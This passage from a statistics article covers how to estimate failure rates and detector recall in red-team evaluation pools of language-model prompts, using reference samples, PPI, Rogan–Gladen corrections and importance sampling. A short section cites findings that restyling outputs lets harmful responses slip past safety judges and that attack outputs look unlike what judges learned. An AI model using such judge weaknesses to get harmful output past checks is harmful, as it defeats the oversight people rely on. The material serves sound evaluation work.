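The first term is the judge's failure rate for the pool, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error in the sample. Mozer shows that this is the same formula as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians described in 1976. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the version for unequal inclusion probabilities, which multiplies each error by its weight. For the running example, the total becomes

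$$\hat T=\sum_{i\in S}y_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\hat y_i+\frac{N-n}{m}\sum_{i\in Q}(y_i-\hat y_i),$$

where $Q$ is again the reference sample. With the detector as the judge, the three terms average 100, 150 and 40, which add up to 290.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's verdicts are fixed before the sample is drawn and the weighted sample gives an unbiased estimate of their total error. But if the evaluator trains or tunes the judge on the same labels, the verdicts depend on the sample. Mozer describes a remedy that splits the labels, so that no label is used both to train the judge and to measure the error of the resulting verdicts.

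How much the method helps depends on the quality of the judge, because the standard error now depends on the variance of $y_i-\hat y_i$ instead of $y_i$. The detector in the running example is wrong about 226 of the unselected prompts, more than the 190 that fail, so using its flags would raise the standard error from 0.58 points to 0.64. A better judge that caught 171 of the 190 failures and raised 47 false alarms would lower the standard error to 0.34 points.

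A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number $\lambda$ that reflects how informative they are. For a simple random sample, the best value is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

For the unselected prompts, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.37, which gives a standard error of 0.55 points. Using the detector's flags then reduces the standard error about as much as 60 extra human labels would.

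### Why judge errors among outliers may not carry over

A team might hope to do without the reference sample by using the selected labels to measure the judge's errors and then correcting the judge's verdicts for the whole pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-team evaluation, gives the failure rate that an imperfect judge reports on average:

$$E[\hat\theta_{\text{judge}}]=R\,\theta+(1-S)(1-\theta),$$

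where $R$ is the judge's recall and $S$ its specificity. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{judge}}+S-1}{R+S-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges. It also lists what each of several methods assumes is the same in the labelled data and the full test data. The table applies these methods to the running example using only the 500 selected labels.

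| Method | Assumed equal among the selected prompts and in the pool | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Failure rate | 20% |
| PPI | Judge's average error | −10.8% |
| Begg–Greenes type | Share of flagged and of unflagged prompts that fail | 4.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Judge's recall and specificity | −24% |
| True value | | 2.9% |

Two of the estimates are negative, which is impossible. The detector overcounts failures among the outliers (170 flags for 100 failures) and undercounts them among the other prompts (150 flags for 190 failures). A correction learned from the outliers therefore subtracts failures from the other prompts' count when it should add them.

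Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when failures are more common in the labelled data than in the test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying the balance of positive and negative cases in the labelled data. But selecting by outlier score also changes *which* failures and non-failures are labelled, and so changes the recall and specificity that the correction uses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that these rates are the same in both datasets can fail if response length, style or prompt type affects the judge.

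Errors in measured specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) bias the result most when failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of small errors for a related method. At a failure rate of 2.9%, an error of one percentage point in the judge's false-alarm rate biases the result about 33 times as much as the same error in its recall. Selecting outliers distorts the false-alarm rate by making false alarms look far more common than they are.

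Studies of real judges suggest that such differences are common. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's outputs could raise the share of harmful responses a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to five kinds of attack and noted that attacks can produce distorted, high-perplexity text unlike the harmful responses judges learned to recognise. Scoring responses by perplexity would pick out this kind of text. One judge's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another, in data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

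*A Coin Flip for Safety* also has a selection problem. Human reviewers labelled 6,642 responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 22% of them harmful. The researchers left out unflagged responses because nearly all would have been harmless. The first judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the data, and the study found that judges tend to be wrong about the same responses. Its conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip may not hold across the full set of responses, many of which are simple refusals.

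The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but cannot account for failures the judge missed. In the running example, the correction would reduce the detector's 320 flags to 147 failures, a rate of 1.5%, which is about half the true rate. A properly weighted random sample of unflagged responses would provide an estimate of the missed failures.

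### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

A judge's errors can also differ between the models under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at grading its answers. The judge's recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

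A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a lead for Gemma. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. The correction divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which is near zero when the judge is close to guessing, so it then magnifies every error.

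PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points had an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, which missed the true difference. As a judge gets worse, $\lambda$ approaches zero and PPI++ comes to rely on the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that PPI-type methods outperform Rogan–Gladen most when the judge is close to guessing.

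Mozer shows that PPI has the same weakness if an evaluator uses one average correction for two groups. The estimated difference is then wrong by the difference between the judge's average errors on the two groups, and collecting more labels does not reduce this bias. A team comparing two models should therefore label both models' responses to the reference prompts and correct each model separately.

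To get more from a small number of human labels, Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, keeping the judge's rates within plausible ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating the rates separately for inputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. A team that selects by outlier score could instead separate selected from unselected inputs, because the judge may behave differently on the two groups. The method reduces random variation but introduces some bias, and if the ranges are fixed and wrong, that bias remains however many labels the team collects.

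## What the reference sample must contain

The weights remove the bias only if the reference sample meets certain conditions. It needs:

- a random draw, with a record of each input's chance of being drawn
- some chance of inclusion for every kind of unselected input
- outlier scores and detector scores for the whole pool
- the same prompting, number of attempts, judge and labelling rules as the selected subset
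- labels from reviewers who cannot see the scores or tell which group an input came from
- both non-failures and failures, including failures that the detector missed

Careful planning is enough for the first five. The last depends on chance and sample size, and it usually determines how many labels a team needs.

### Drawing from all the unselected inputs

Suppose 500 of the 9,500 unselected prompts in the running example are non-English, and 50 of those fail. The 9,000 English prompts contain the other 140 failures. A team that wants to look closely at the non-English prompts draws 250 prompts from each group. On average, it finds 25 failures among the non-English prompts and about 4 among the English ones, a combined rate of 5.8%. Applied to all 9,500 prompts, that rate gives an estimate of about 550 failures, when the actual number is 190. If the team has recorded each prompt's chance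 of being drawn, it can give each English prompt a weight of 36 and each non-English prompt a weight of 2, and the estimate then averages 190.

If the team has no reviewers for the other languages and leaves those prompts out, its labels describe only the English ones. Scaling up their 1.6% failure rate would give an estimate of about 148 failures. The error in that estimate is fairly small, but the team can't tell how small from its labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove for document screening that labels from one part of a collection cannot bound the number of relevant documents in the rest without further assumptions.

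Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combine the first two requirements by assuming that researchers know every document's chance of getting an expert label and that this chance is above zero. Convenient substitutes for a random draw do not satisfy this assumption. The data on which the evaluator fitted the outlier score may come from another source. Comparing the 500 highest-scoring prompts with the 500 lowest leaves out the 9,000 in between. Reviewers can also bias a random sample by skipping hard cases. Suppose a sample of 500 contains 10 failures, which implies 190 failures among the unselected prompts. If reviewers skip 50 hard prompts that include 5 of those failures, the remaining 450 labels imply only about 106.

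### Keeping the scores and the procedure

An analyst who receives 1,000 labels without outlier scores cannot tell which have a weight of 1 and which have a weight of 19. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) likewise states that when a study picks patient records by an easily obtained stand-in for the diagnosis, the analysis has to include the stand-in's value.

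The reference sample needs detector scores because teams often change the cut-off later and cannot recompute recall without them. The scores also help a team use its labels better. The detector flags 150 of the unselected prompts. If the team labels all of these and uses the other 350 of its 500 labels on a random sample of the unflagged ones, the standard error of recall stays at about 10 percentage points, but the team also learns the detector's precision exactly.

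Both groups also need to be tested the same way. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response on each attempt. About 10% of the prompts will draw one if each is tried once, but about 65% will if each is tried ten times. A team that tries the selected prompts ten times and the reference prompts once would therefore find a large difference between identical groups. Using a different system prompt, model version or judge for each group can have the same effect, as can reviewing borderline answers differently.

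### Labelling without sight of the scores

Reviewers who know that the detector left a response unflagged may be more likely to call it harmless. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a similar effect with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. Those annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the model's F1 against the resulting labels was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when annotators worked alone.

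In the running example, a sample of 500 contains about seven failures that the detector missed. If reviewers defer to the detector on three of them, estimated recall rises from 51% to 63%. Labeling more prompts would not correct this, because the reviewers would make the same error on them.

The effect varies between tasks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class for each object with annotators who did not. The proposals clearly biased the labels in some image collections, but biased them weakly or not at all in another. This comparison is an easy way to check for bias, since it needs only a small set of labels made without proposals.

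Automated judges need blinding too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 other messages, showing it a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The evidence from medical trials is less certain. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a meta-analysis, found that trials may overestimate a treatment's benefits when assessors know which treatment each patient received. It rates the certainty of this as low for comparisons across trials and moderate for comparisons within the same trial.

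The simplest precaution is to shuffle the selected and reference responses into one queue and remove the scores and flags. If reviewers labelled the selected subset months earlier, the team can mix a random part of it back into the queue to see whether their standards have changed.

### Why missed failures matter most

Because 98% of the unselected prompts do not fail, almost any random sample contains plenty of non-failures for estimating specificity, but failures are scarce. Suppose the team labels only 100 reference prompts, so that each has a weight of 95. There is a 13% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimated recall is 90%, the same as in the biased subset. If the sample contains one failure and the detector missed it, the estimated number of failures rises to 195 and the estimated recall falls to 90 out of 195, or 46%. With two missed failures, it falls to 31%. If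 the detector instead caught the only failure in the sample, the estimated recall rises to 95%.

The true recall is 51%, but a sample of 100 has about a 24% chance of containing no missed failures, and the estimate is then at least 90%. Webber (2012) describes the same problem in document search in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. In one example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it does not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. Labeling 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest gives recall estimates that average 31%. About one sample in twenty from the rest contains no relevant documents, and the estimate is then 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems this way have an incentive to label fewer documents.

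Reporting a confidence interval removes much of that incentive. If none of 100 reference prompts fails, up to about 280 of the 9,500 could still fail, at 95% confidence. If the detector missed all 280, its recall would be only 24%. A team that reports this lower limit instead of the 90% estimate gains nothing from a small sample.

The way an interval is calculated also affects how often it contains the true recall. Webber simulated large legal searches in which relevant documents were rare. The 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true recall 86% of the time on average. Intervals that combined ranges of plausible counts estimated for each part of the collection reached 95%. For one team in a 2009 evaluation of legal search, the normal interval for recall ran from 49% to 107%, while Webber's preferred interval ran from 45% to 93%.

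A team cannot make up a shortage of failures by adding known ones, such as cases from user complaints. Those cases help developers, but nobody knows how likely each one was to be found, so they cannot be weighted. Users also tend to report conspicuous failures, which the detector may be good at catching.

A team also cannot simply choose how many failures its reference sample contains. To measure a judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot set with ten examples of each class, then adding labels for whichever class adds more uncertainty. Among the unselected prompts, finding the first ten failures would take about 500 labels. The number of failures in a random sample also varies by chance, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes for its own simulations. A random sample of 500 from the running example would usually contain between 4 and 16.

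In *Combining Active Learning and Learning to Reject for Anomaly Detection*, Stradiotti, Perini and Davis (2024) also need unbiased labels to judge an anomaly detector, but a purely random draw is likely to contain only normal cases. As a compromise, they spread their labels evenly over the detector's predicted probabilities. An evaluator using this design would have to weight the results, because it oversamples rare, high-scoring cases.

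### What a few missed cases did in medical studies

Cronin and Vickers examined this problem most thoroughly. In their screening example from the previous section, the correction lowers recall from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The corrected recall depends on 5 missed cancers found among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. It would be 63% with 4 missed cancers, 77% with 2, and 87% with 1. A 95% interval for the underlying rate of missed cancers in such patients runs from 4% to 27%, so chance could easily have produced 2 cases instead of 5.

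The corrected AUC was also unstable in their simulations. The true AUC was 0.750, and about 10% of people were examined, mostly high scorers. Five repetitions with the same 5,000 people gave corrected AUCs of 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. The number of ill people found in the lower half of the test scores ranged from none to four.

That number does not fully determine the estimate. Two repetitions each found two such people, yet one gave an AUC of 0.690 and the other 0.550. Unequal chances of being examined probably explain much of the difference. Only 0.6% of people in the lowest tenth of scores were examined, so one ill person found there represents about 170 people. In the fifth tenth, where 4.1% were examined, one ill person represents about 24. A simple random reference sample avoids this source of instability because it gives every unselected input the same weight.

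Cronin and Vickers also counted how often 95% intervals contained the true AUC over 2,000 repetitions.

| Share examined | Who was examined | Repetitions with no ill person found in the lowest fifth of scores | Intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly high scorers | 83% | 77% |
| 30% | Mostly high scorers | 41% | 89% |
| 60% | Mostly high scorers | 1% | 93% |
| 10% | People across the whole range | 25% | 93% |
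| 60% | Almost only the top six tenths | 98% | 67% |

The last two rows are the most useful for planning. About 500 examinations spread over the whole range gave more reliable intervals than 3,000 concentrated on high scorers. The intervals came from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled cases and recalculates the estimate. If the labelled cases include no missed failure, no resample can include one either, so the intervals are too narrow.

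Published studies have the same weakness. One study of a cervical cancer test examined 122 of its 435 participants, found no missed cases, and reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and reported a recall of 65%. Its result was much steadier, since recall would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

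In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, no cancer was found among men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels. The reported AUC for men under 60 was 0.86, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding one cancer in the lowest-PSA group would have lowered it to about 0.78. They think this group of about 2,300 men contained well over 100 cancers, based on another trial that took biopsies regardless of the blood test result. They advise against estimating accuracy at PSA levels where nobody gets a biopsy, and suggest planning from the start to take a random sample of patients with negative tests.

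### How many inputs to label

If a share $p$ of the unselected inputs fail, the chance that $m$ random ones include no failure is about $(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate among unselected inputs | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Labels for ten failures on average |
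|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 |
| 5% | 59 | 200 |
| 2% | 149 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |

If a team labels 149 random inputs and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2%. At that rate, 190 of the 9,500 unselected prompts could still fail. The limit assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if reviewers recognise at least 80% of failures, dividing the limit by 0.8 gives a valid one, here 2.5%.

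One or two failures can change such a limit a lot. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter leaves out 70,000 documents and reviewers label a random 300 of them. If none of the 300 is relevant, at most 853 of the 70,000 are relevant, at 97.5% confidence. One relevant document in the sample raises the limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668.

A cleverer design cannot avoid most of this labelling unless it relies on assumptions about where the failures are. Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than 95 of the 9,500 unselected prompts fail. A simple random sample needs 295 labelled prompts with no failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower bound for every method that works for any pattern of failures. A method that wrongly passes a pool at most 5% of the time, and passes it at least 90% of the time when no unselected prompt fails, must label at least 85 unselected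 prompts on average. This holds even if the method chooses each prompt based on earlier labels and also labels the whole selected subset.

To estimate recall, the reference sample must contain failures the detector missed, which make up 1.4% of the unselected prompts. The team needs 213 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure and about 710 to see ten on average. Reducing the standard error of recall from 10 percentage points to 5 would take about 1,760 reference labels.

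Standard sample sizes can therefore be misleading. Lawyers who search large document collections have often used random samples of about 2,400, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how 2,399 became a fixed sample size in the field. But that margin applies to a simple proportion near 50%, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the margin for recall is several times larger. In the running example, a reference sample of 2,400 gives a margin of about 8 points for recall. A sample of 385, which would give 5 points for a simple proportion, gives about 23 for recall.

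The team should fix the detector, the selection rule and the sample size before anyone sees the reference labels. If it stops sampling as soon as the result looks good, the usual confidence limits no longer hold. If it uses the missed failures to improve the detector, it needs a new random sample to measure the improved version, because it has fitted that version to the old sample's failures.

### Duplicates and clusters

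Red-team pools often contain many versions of the same attack. Suppose the 9,500 unselected prompts consist of 950 templates with ten paraphrases each, and that 19 templates fail in every version. If the team draws 500 individual prompts at random, it is almost certain to find a failure. If it instead draws 50 templates at random and labels all ten versions of each, it still has 500 labels, but the chance of finding no failure is about 35%. All ten versions of a template give the same result in this example, so the 500 labels provide no more information than 50 labels, one per template.

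In general, if the team draws whole clusters of $b$ inputs and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1+(b-1)\rho.$$

With $b=10$, the factor is 10 when $\rho=1$ and 2.8 when $\rho=0.2$. At 2.8, 500 labels give about as much information as 180 independent ones, so an interval that ignores the clusters is much too narrow.

Drawing prompts one at a time solves this problem for the pool, however many paraphrases it contains, but not for attacks that nobody has written yet. Ten failures from two templates are evidence of two weaknesses, and a new set of templates might reveal no weaknesses or several.

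Alternatively, the team can draw templates at random and then one version of each, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend for testing how a filter handles altered documents. The labels are then independent and the exact limits apply, but the estimate weights every template equally. If some templates have two versions and others have 200, the estimate can differ greatly from the failure rate per prompt.

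Exact duplicates require a similar choice. If 300 users sent the same request, a team that wants the failure rate per request should keep all 300 copies, while a team that wants the rate per distinct request should remove the duplicates before computing scores. Close paraphrases can also distort selection. If the evaluator fits a nearest-neighbour score on the pool itself, an attack with many close paraphrases gets a low score because its neighbours are near. Families of attacks may then be missing from the selected subset, and only the reference sample can reveal them.

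### Separate conclusions for subgroups

A sample large enough for the whole pool may be far too small for a group within it. The unselected prompts include 500 in languages other than English, and a simple random sample of 500 unselected prompts would include about 26 of them. If none of the 26 failed, the failure rate in those languages could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. To lower that upper limit to 2%, the team would need about 149 labels from that group with no failures, or somewhat fewer because the group is small.

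The team needs more labels if it wants several such conclusions to hold together. To have a 95% chance that the limits for ten subgroups are all correct, it needs 263 labels without a failure in each subgroup, according to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, or 2,630 in total. They split the permitted 5% risk of error equally between the subgroups, and the number of labels each one needs grows only logarithmically as its share of the risk shrinks. The team should choose the subgroups in advance, because if it looks for patterns afterwards, some group will probably look unusually safe or unsafe by chance.

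Drawing extra labels from a small group does not distort the overall estimate, provided that the team weights them as before.

### Testing the selected subset for bias

The team can also use the reference sample to test directly whether the selected subset is biased. As shown earlier, the bias in the failure rate equals $(1-f)(\theta_S-\theta_U)$, where $f$ is the share of the pool that the team selected. With the reference sample, the team can estimate the missing term $\theta_U$, the failure rate of the unselected inputs.

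In the running example, 100 of the 500 selected prompts fail, compared with about 10 of 500 reference prompts, a difference of 18 percentage points. Only the unselected rate has sampling error here. Its Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%, so the difference lies between 16.4 and 18.9 points. Multiplying by 0.95 gives a bias between 15.5 and 18.0 points, and the true value is 17.1.

If the team wants to know whether unusual prompts fail more often in general, and both groups are like random samples from a wider population, the failure rate in the selected group is uncertain too. An interval that allows for this runs from about 14 to 22 points.

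Recall must be tested separately, because two groups can fail equally often while the detector catches very different shares of their failures. The detector catches 90% of the selected failures and about 3 of the 10 in the reference sample. An exact 95% interval for 3 out of 10 runs from 7% to 65%, so recall is clearly lower among the unselected prompts. If the sample had only two failures and the detector caught one, the interval would run from 1% to 99%, too wide to show a difference.

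Small differences in rare failures take many more reference labels to detect than large biases do, and they can matter more for safety. About 30 reference labels would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate among unselected prompts from a 20% rate among selected ones. In the earlier variant where outliers fail less often, 1% of the selected prompts fail and 2% of the others do, so the subset makes the system look about twice as safe as it is. With 100 reference labels, a team has a 27% chance of finding exactly one failure, in which case both groups would show a 1% rate and the team might conclude that its selection was harmless. But one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The team would need roughly 900 reference labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

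A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the subset is unbiased unless the interval is narrow. The team can decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate, and call the subset unbiased only if the whole interval falls within that limit. Suppose both groups have a true failure rate of 1%. With 500 reference labels and 5 failures, the interval for the unselected rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, so the team cannot rule out a rate twice as high. With 2,000 labels and 20 failures, it narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%.

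## Sampling by outlier score with known probabilities

A reference sample corrects for a hard cut-off after the evaluator has applied it. The evaluator can instead avoid a cut-off by giving every input some chance of selection, giving high-scoring inputs a higher chance, and weighting the results to account for these probabilities. The evaluator can then use the same labels to find failures and to estimate how often they occur.

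### Importance sampling

Suppose the evaluator makes $M$ draws, each of which picks input $i$ with probability $q_i$ and then puts it back. A uniform draw would pick it with probability $1/N$. The ratio of the two is the input's importance weight:

$$w_i=\frac{1/N}{q_i}=\frac{1}{Nq_i}.$$

An input that the design favours fourfold has a weight of 1/4. The estimate is the average weighted outcome, where $i_m$ is the input picked in draw $m$:

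$$\hat\theta_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{i_m}y_{i_m}.$$

Each draw gives the right answer on average, because the selection probability cancels:

$$E[w_{i_m}y_{i_m}]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\,\frac{y_i}{Nq_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i=\theta.$$

This is the same reasoning as for Horvitz–Thompson weights, applied to single draws. The cancellation requires $q_i > 0$ for every input that fails, which is the coverage condition. The evaluator does not know which inputs fail, so in practice every input needs a positive probability.

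The evaluator also needs to know the probability of drawing each input. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) estimates the share of anomalies in a dataset by weighting each queried input by how common its anomaly score is in the data relative to the queried inputs. Its proof assumes that the score determines whether an input is an anomaly. An evaluator who records the probability of every draw does not need that assumption.

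### How strongly to favour outliers

Let $\bar w_F$ be the average weight of the inputs that fail. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{IS}})=\frac{\theta(\bar w_F-\theta)}{M}.$$

Under uniform sampling every weight is 1, so the variance is the usual $\theta(1-\theta)/M$. Sampling by score is therefore more precise than uniform sampling only if the failing inputs have an average weight below 1.

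Sampling by a score that is unrelated to failure increases the variance of the estimate. If the evaluator draws half the pool 1.5 times as often as uniform sampling would and the other half 0.5 times as often, their weights are 0.67 and 2. Failures spread evenly over both halves have an average weight of 1.33, so the variance rises by at least a third.

In the running example, 20% of the 500 outliers fail and 2% of the other 9,500 prompts do. The table shows what 200 draws would achieve if the evaluator favoured the outliers to different degrees.

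| How often each outlier is drawn, relative to each other prompt | Draws that fail, on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 5.8 | 1.19 points |
| 3.2 times | 9.1 | 1.09 points |
| 10 times | 16.4 | 1.19 points |
| 100 times | 34.2 | 2.38 points |

Outliers fail ten times as often as other prompts. Drawing them ten times as often finds almost three times as many failures as uniform sampling, with the same precision. The most precise estimate comes from drawing inputs in proportion to the square root of their chance of failing, which here means drawing outliers about 3.2 times as often as other prompts. This lowers the standard error by only 8% compared with uniform sampling, because two thirds of the failures are outside the outlier group. The same draws can also measure the detector's recall, but with a standard error of about 20 percentage points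 in the first three rows and 41 in the last.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses the square-root rule to estimate how often an AI agent fails from a random starting condition. It draws a condition from the ordinary distribution and accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The prediction comes from a model of failure. An outlier score doesn't estimate the chance of failure, so an evaluator who has only that score must guess how the failure rate rises with it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) accordingly advises judging any gain in precision from the observed weights and outcomes instead of assuming it from the design.

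### Mixing in uniform draws

Importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but it can also give an estimate with infinite variance, as Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo*. In a finite pool, the variance is finite if every input has a nonzero chance of being sampled, but it can still be very large.

Suppose 100 failures in a pool of 10,000 look so ordinary that each has a weight of 1,000. Together they contribute one percentage point to the failure rate. A sample of 200 draws has only a 0.2% chance of including any of them, so nearly every sample misses that point. If one does appear, it adds 1,000/200 = 5 to the estimated failure rate, or 500 percentage points. The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but no single sample gives a sensible answer. The standard error calculated from a typical sample doesn't reflect this problem, because the sample contains none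 of the heavily weighted failures.

The remedy is to make a share $\lambda$ of the draws uniformly at random:

$$\tilde q_i=(1-\lambda)q_i+\frac{\lambda}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{1}{N\tilde q_i}\le\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, no weight can exceed 5. The 200 draws now have a 33% chance of including at least one of the 100 ordinary-looking failures, and each such failure drawn adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. The drawback is small because no input's weight rises by more than a factor of $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 25%. Hesterberg (1995) recommended this way of bounding the weights in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. The evaluator must calculate every draw's weight from the combined probability $\tilde q_i$, whether the score or the uniform rule produced the draw.

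The uniform draws work much like a reference sample, except that they come from the whole pool instead of only the unselected inputs.

### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues followed this approach in DeepEST, a method for finding a classifier's errors while estimating its accuracy. It can use several scores, including the surprise scores LSA and DSA. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the first input uniformly at random and label it.
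2. For each further draw, use the score with probability 0.8. Otherwise draw uniformly from the inputs that remain.
3. Record the overall probability of the input drawn, label it, and calculate an estimate of the failure rate.
4. After the last draw, average the estimates.

The score-guided draws use links between inputs. When a labelled input has a score above a threshold, it gains a link to every remaining input, and the strength of each link is the remaining input's own score. For DSA, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. All links to the same input have the same strength, so once any labelled input has passed the threshold, a guided draw simply picks remaining inputs in proportion to their scores. The probability of picking input $i$ in draw $k$ is then

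$$q_{k,i}=0.8\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{h}s_h}+0.2\,\frac{1}{N-k+1},$$

where the sum covers the remaining inputs. Although Guerriero and colleagues call the sampling adaptive, the draws depend only on scores and not on whether earlier inputs failed.

The estimate after draw $k$ is

$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{drawn earlier}}y_j+\frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\Big).$$

The first term counts the failures already found. The second estimates the number among the inputs that remained before the draw, and it is right on average because the probability cancels as before. Every $z_k$ is therefore unbiased, and so is the final estimate of the failure rate from $n$ tests:

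$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\Big(y_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n}z_k\Big).$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the accuracy.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and image collection, each with a pool of 10,000 images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table shows averages over 30 repetitions with 200 labels each. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of DeepEST, so a value below 1 means DeepEST had the larger error.

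| Network and images | Failure rate in pool | Failures found, random | Failures found, DSA | Relative precision, DSA | Failures found, LSA | Relative precision, LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 30.2 | 1.3 | 22.4 | 2.5 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 37.6 | 0.85 | 24.1 | 1.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 16.8 | 0.22 | 14.8 | 1.04 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 98.3 | 0.21 | 38.1 | 0.96 |
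| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 78.2 | 0.24 | 67.5 | 0.23 |

On the digits, DSA found 14 to 16 times as many failures as random sampling and estimated accuracy about as well. With only 30 repetitions, chance could easily produce a ratio between 0.5 and 2, so the ratio of 1.3 is not clear evidence of an improvement. The values near 0.2 are much too low for chance to explain. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the 200 labels chosen using DSA estimated accuracy only about as well as 44 random ones would have.

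All these estimates are unbiased, but this means only that their errors average out over many repetitions. An evaluator who runs the test once may still get an estimate with a large error.

The variance formula helps explain the poor results. A relative precision of 0.22 implies that the average failure of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 had a weight of roughly 4.3, close to the maximum of 5. Most of its failures must therefore have had low surprise scores. Guerriero and colleagues found the same when they labelled all the images. The chance of failure rose steeply with surprise on the digits but hardly at all with DSA on CIFAR-10. For CN12, DSA found 2.6 times as many failures as random sampling, but its estimate was only a fifth as precise.

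Guerriero and colleagues also guided the draws by the network's confidence, which measures how uncertain the network is, not how unusual an image is. These draws found the most failures in all five cases, but their estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. Combining confidence with DSA gave estimates 2.8 to 17 times as precise as those from random sampling in three cases and less precise in the other two.

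### Simpler designs with the same scores

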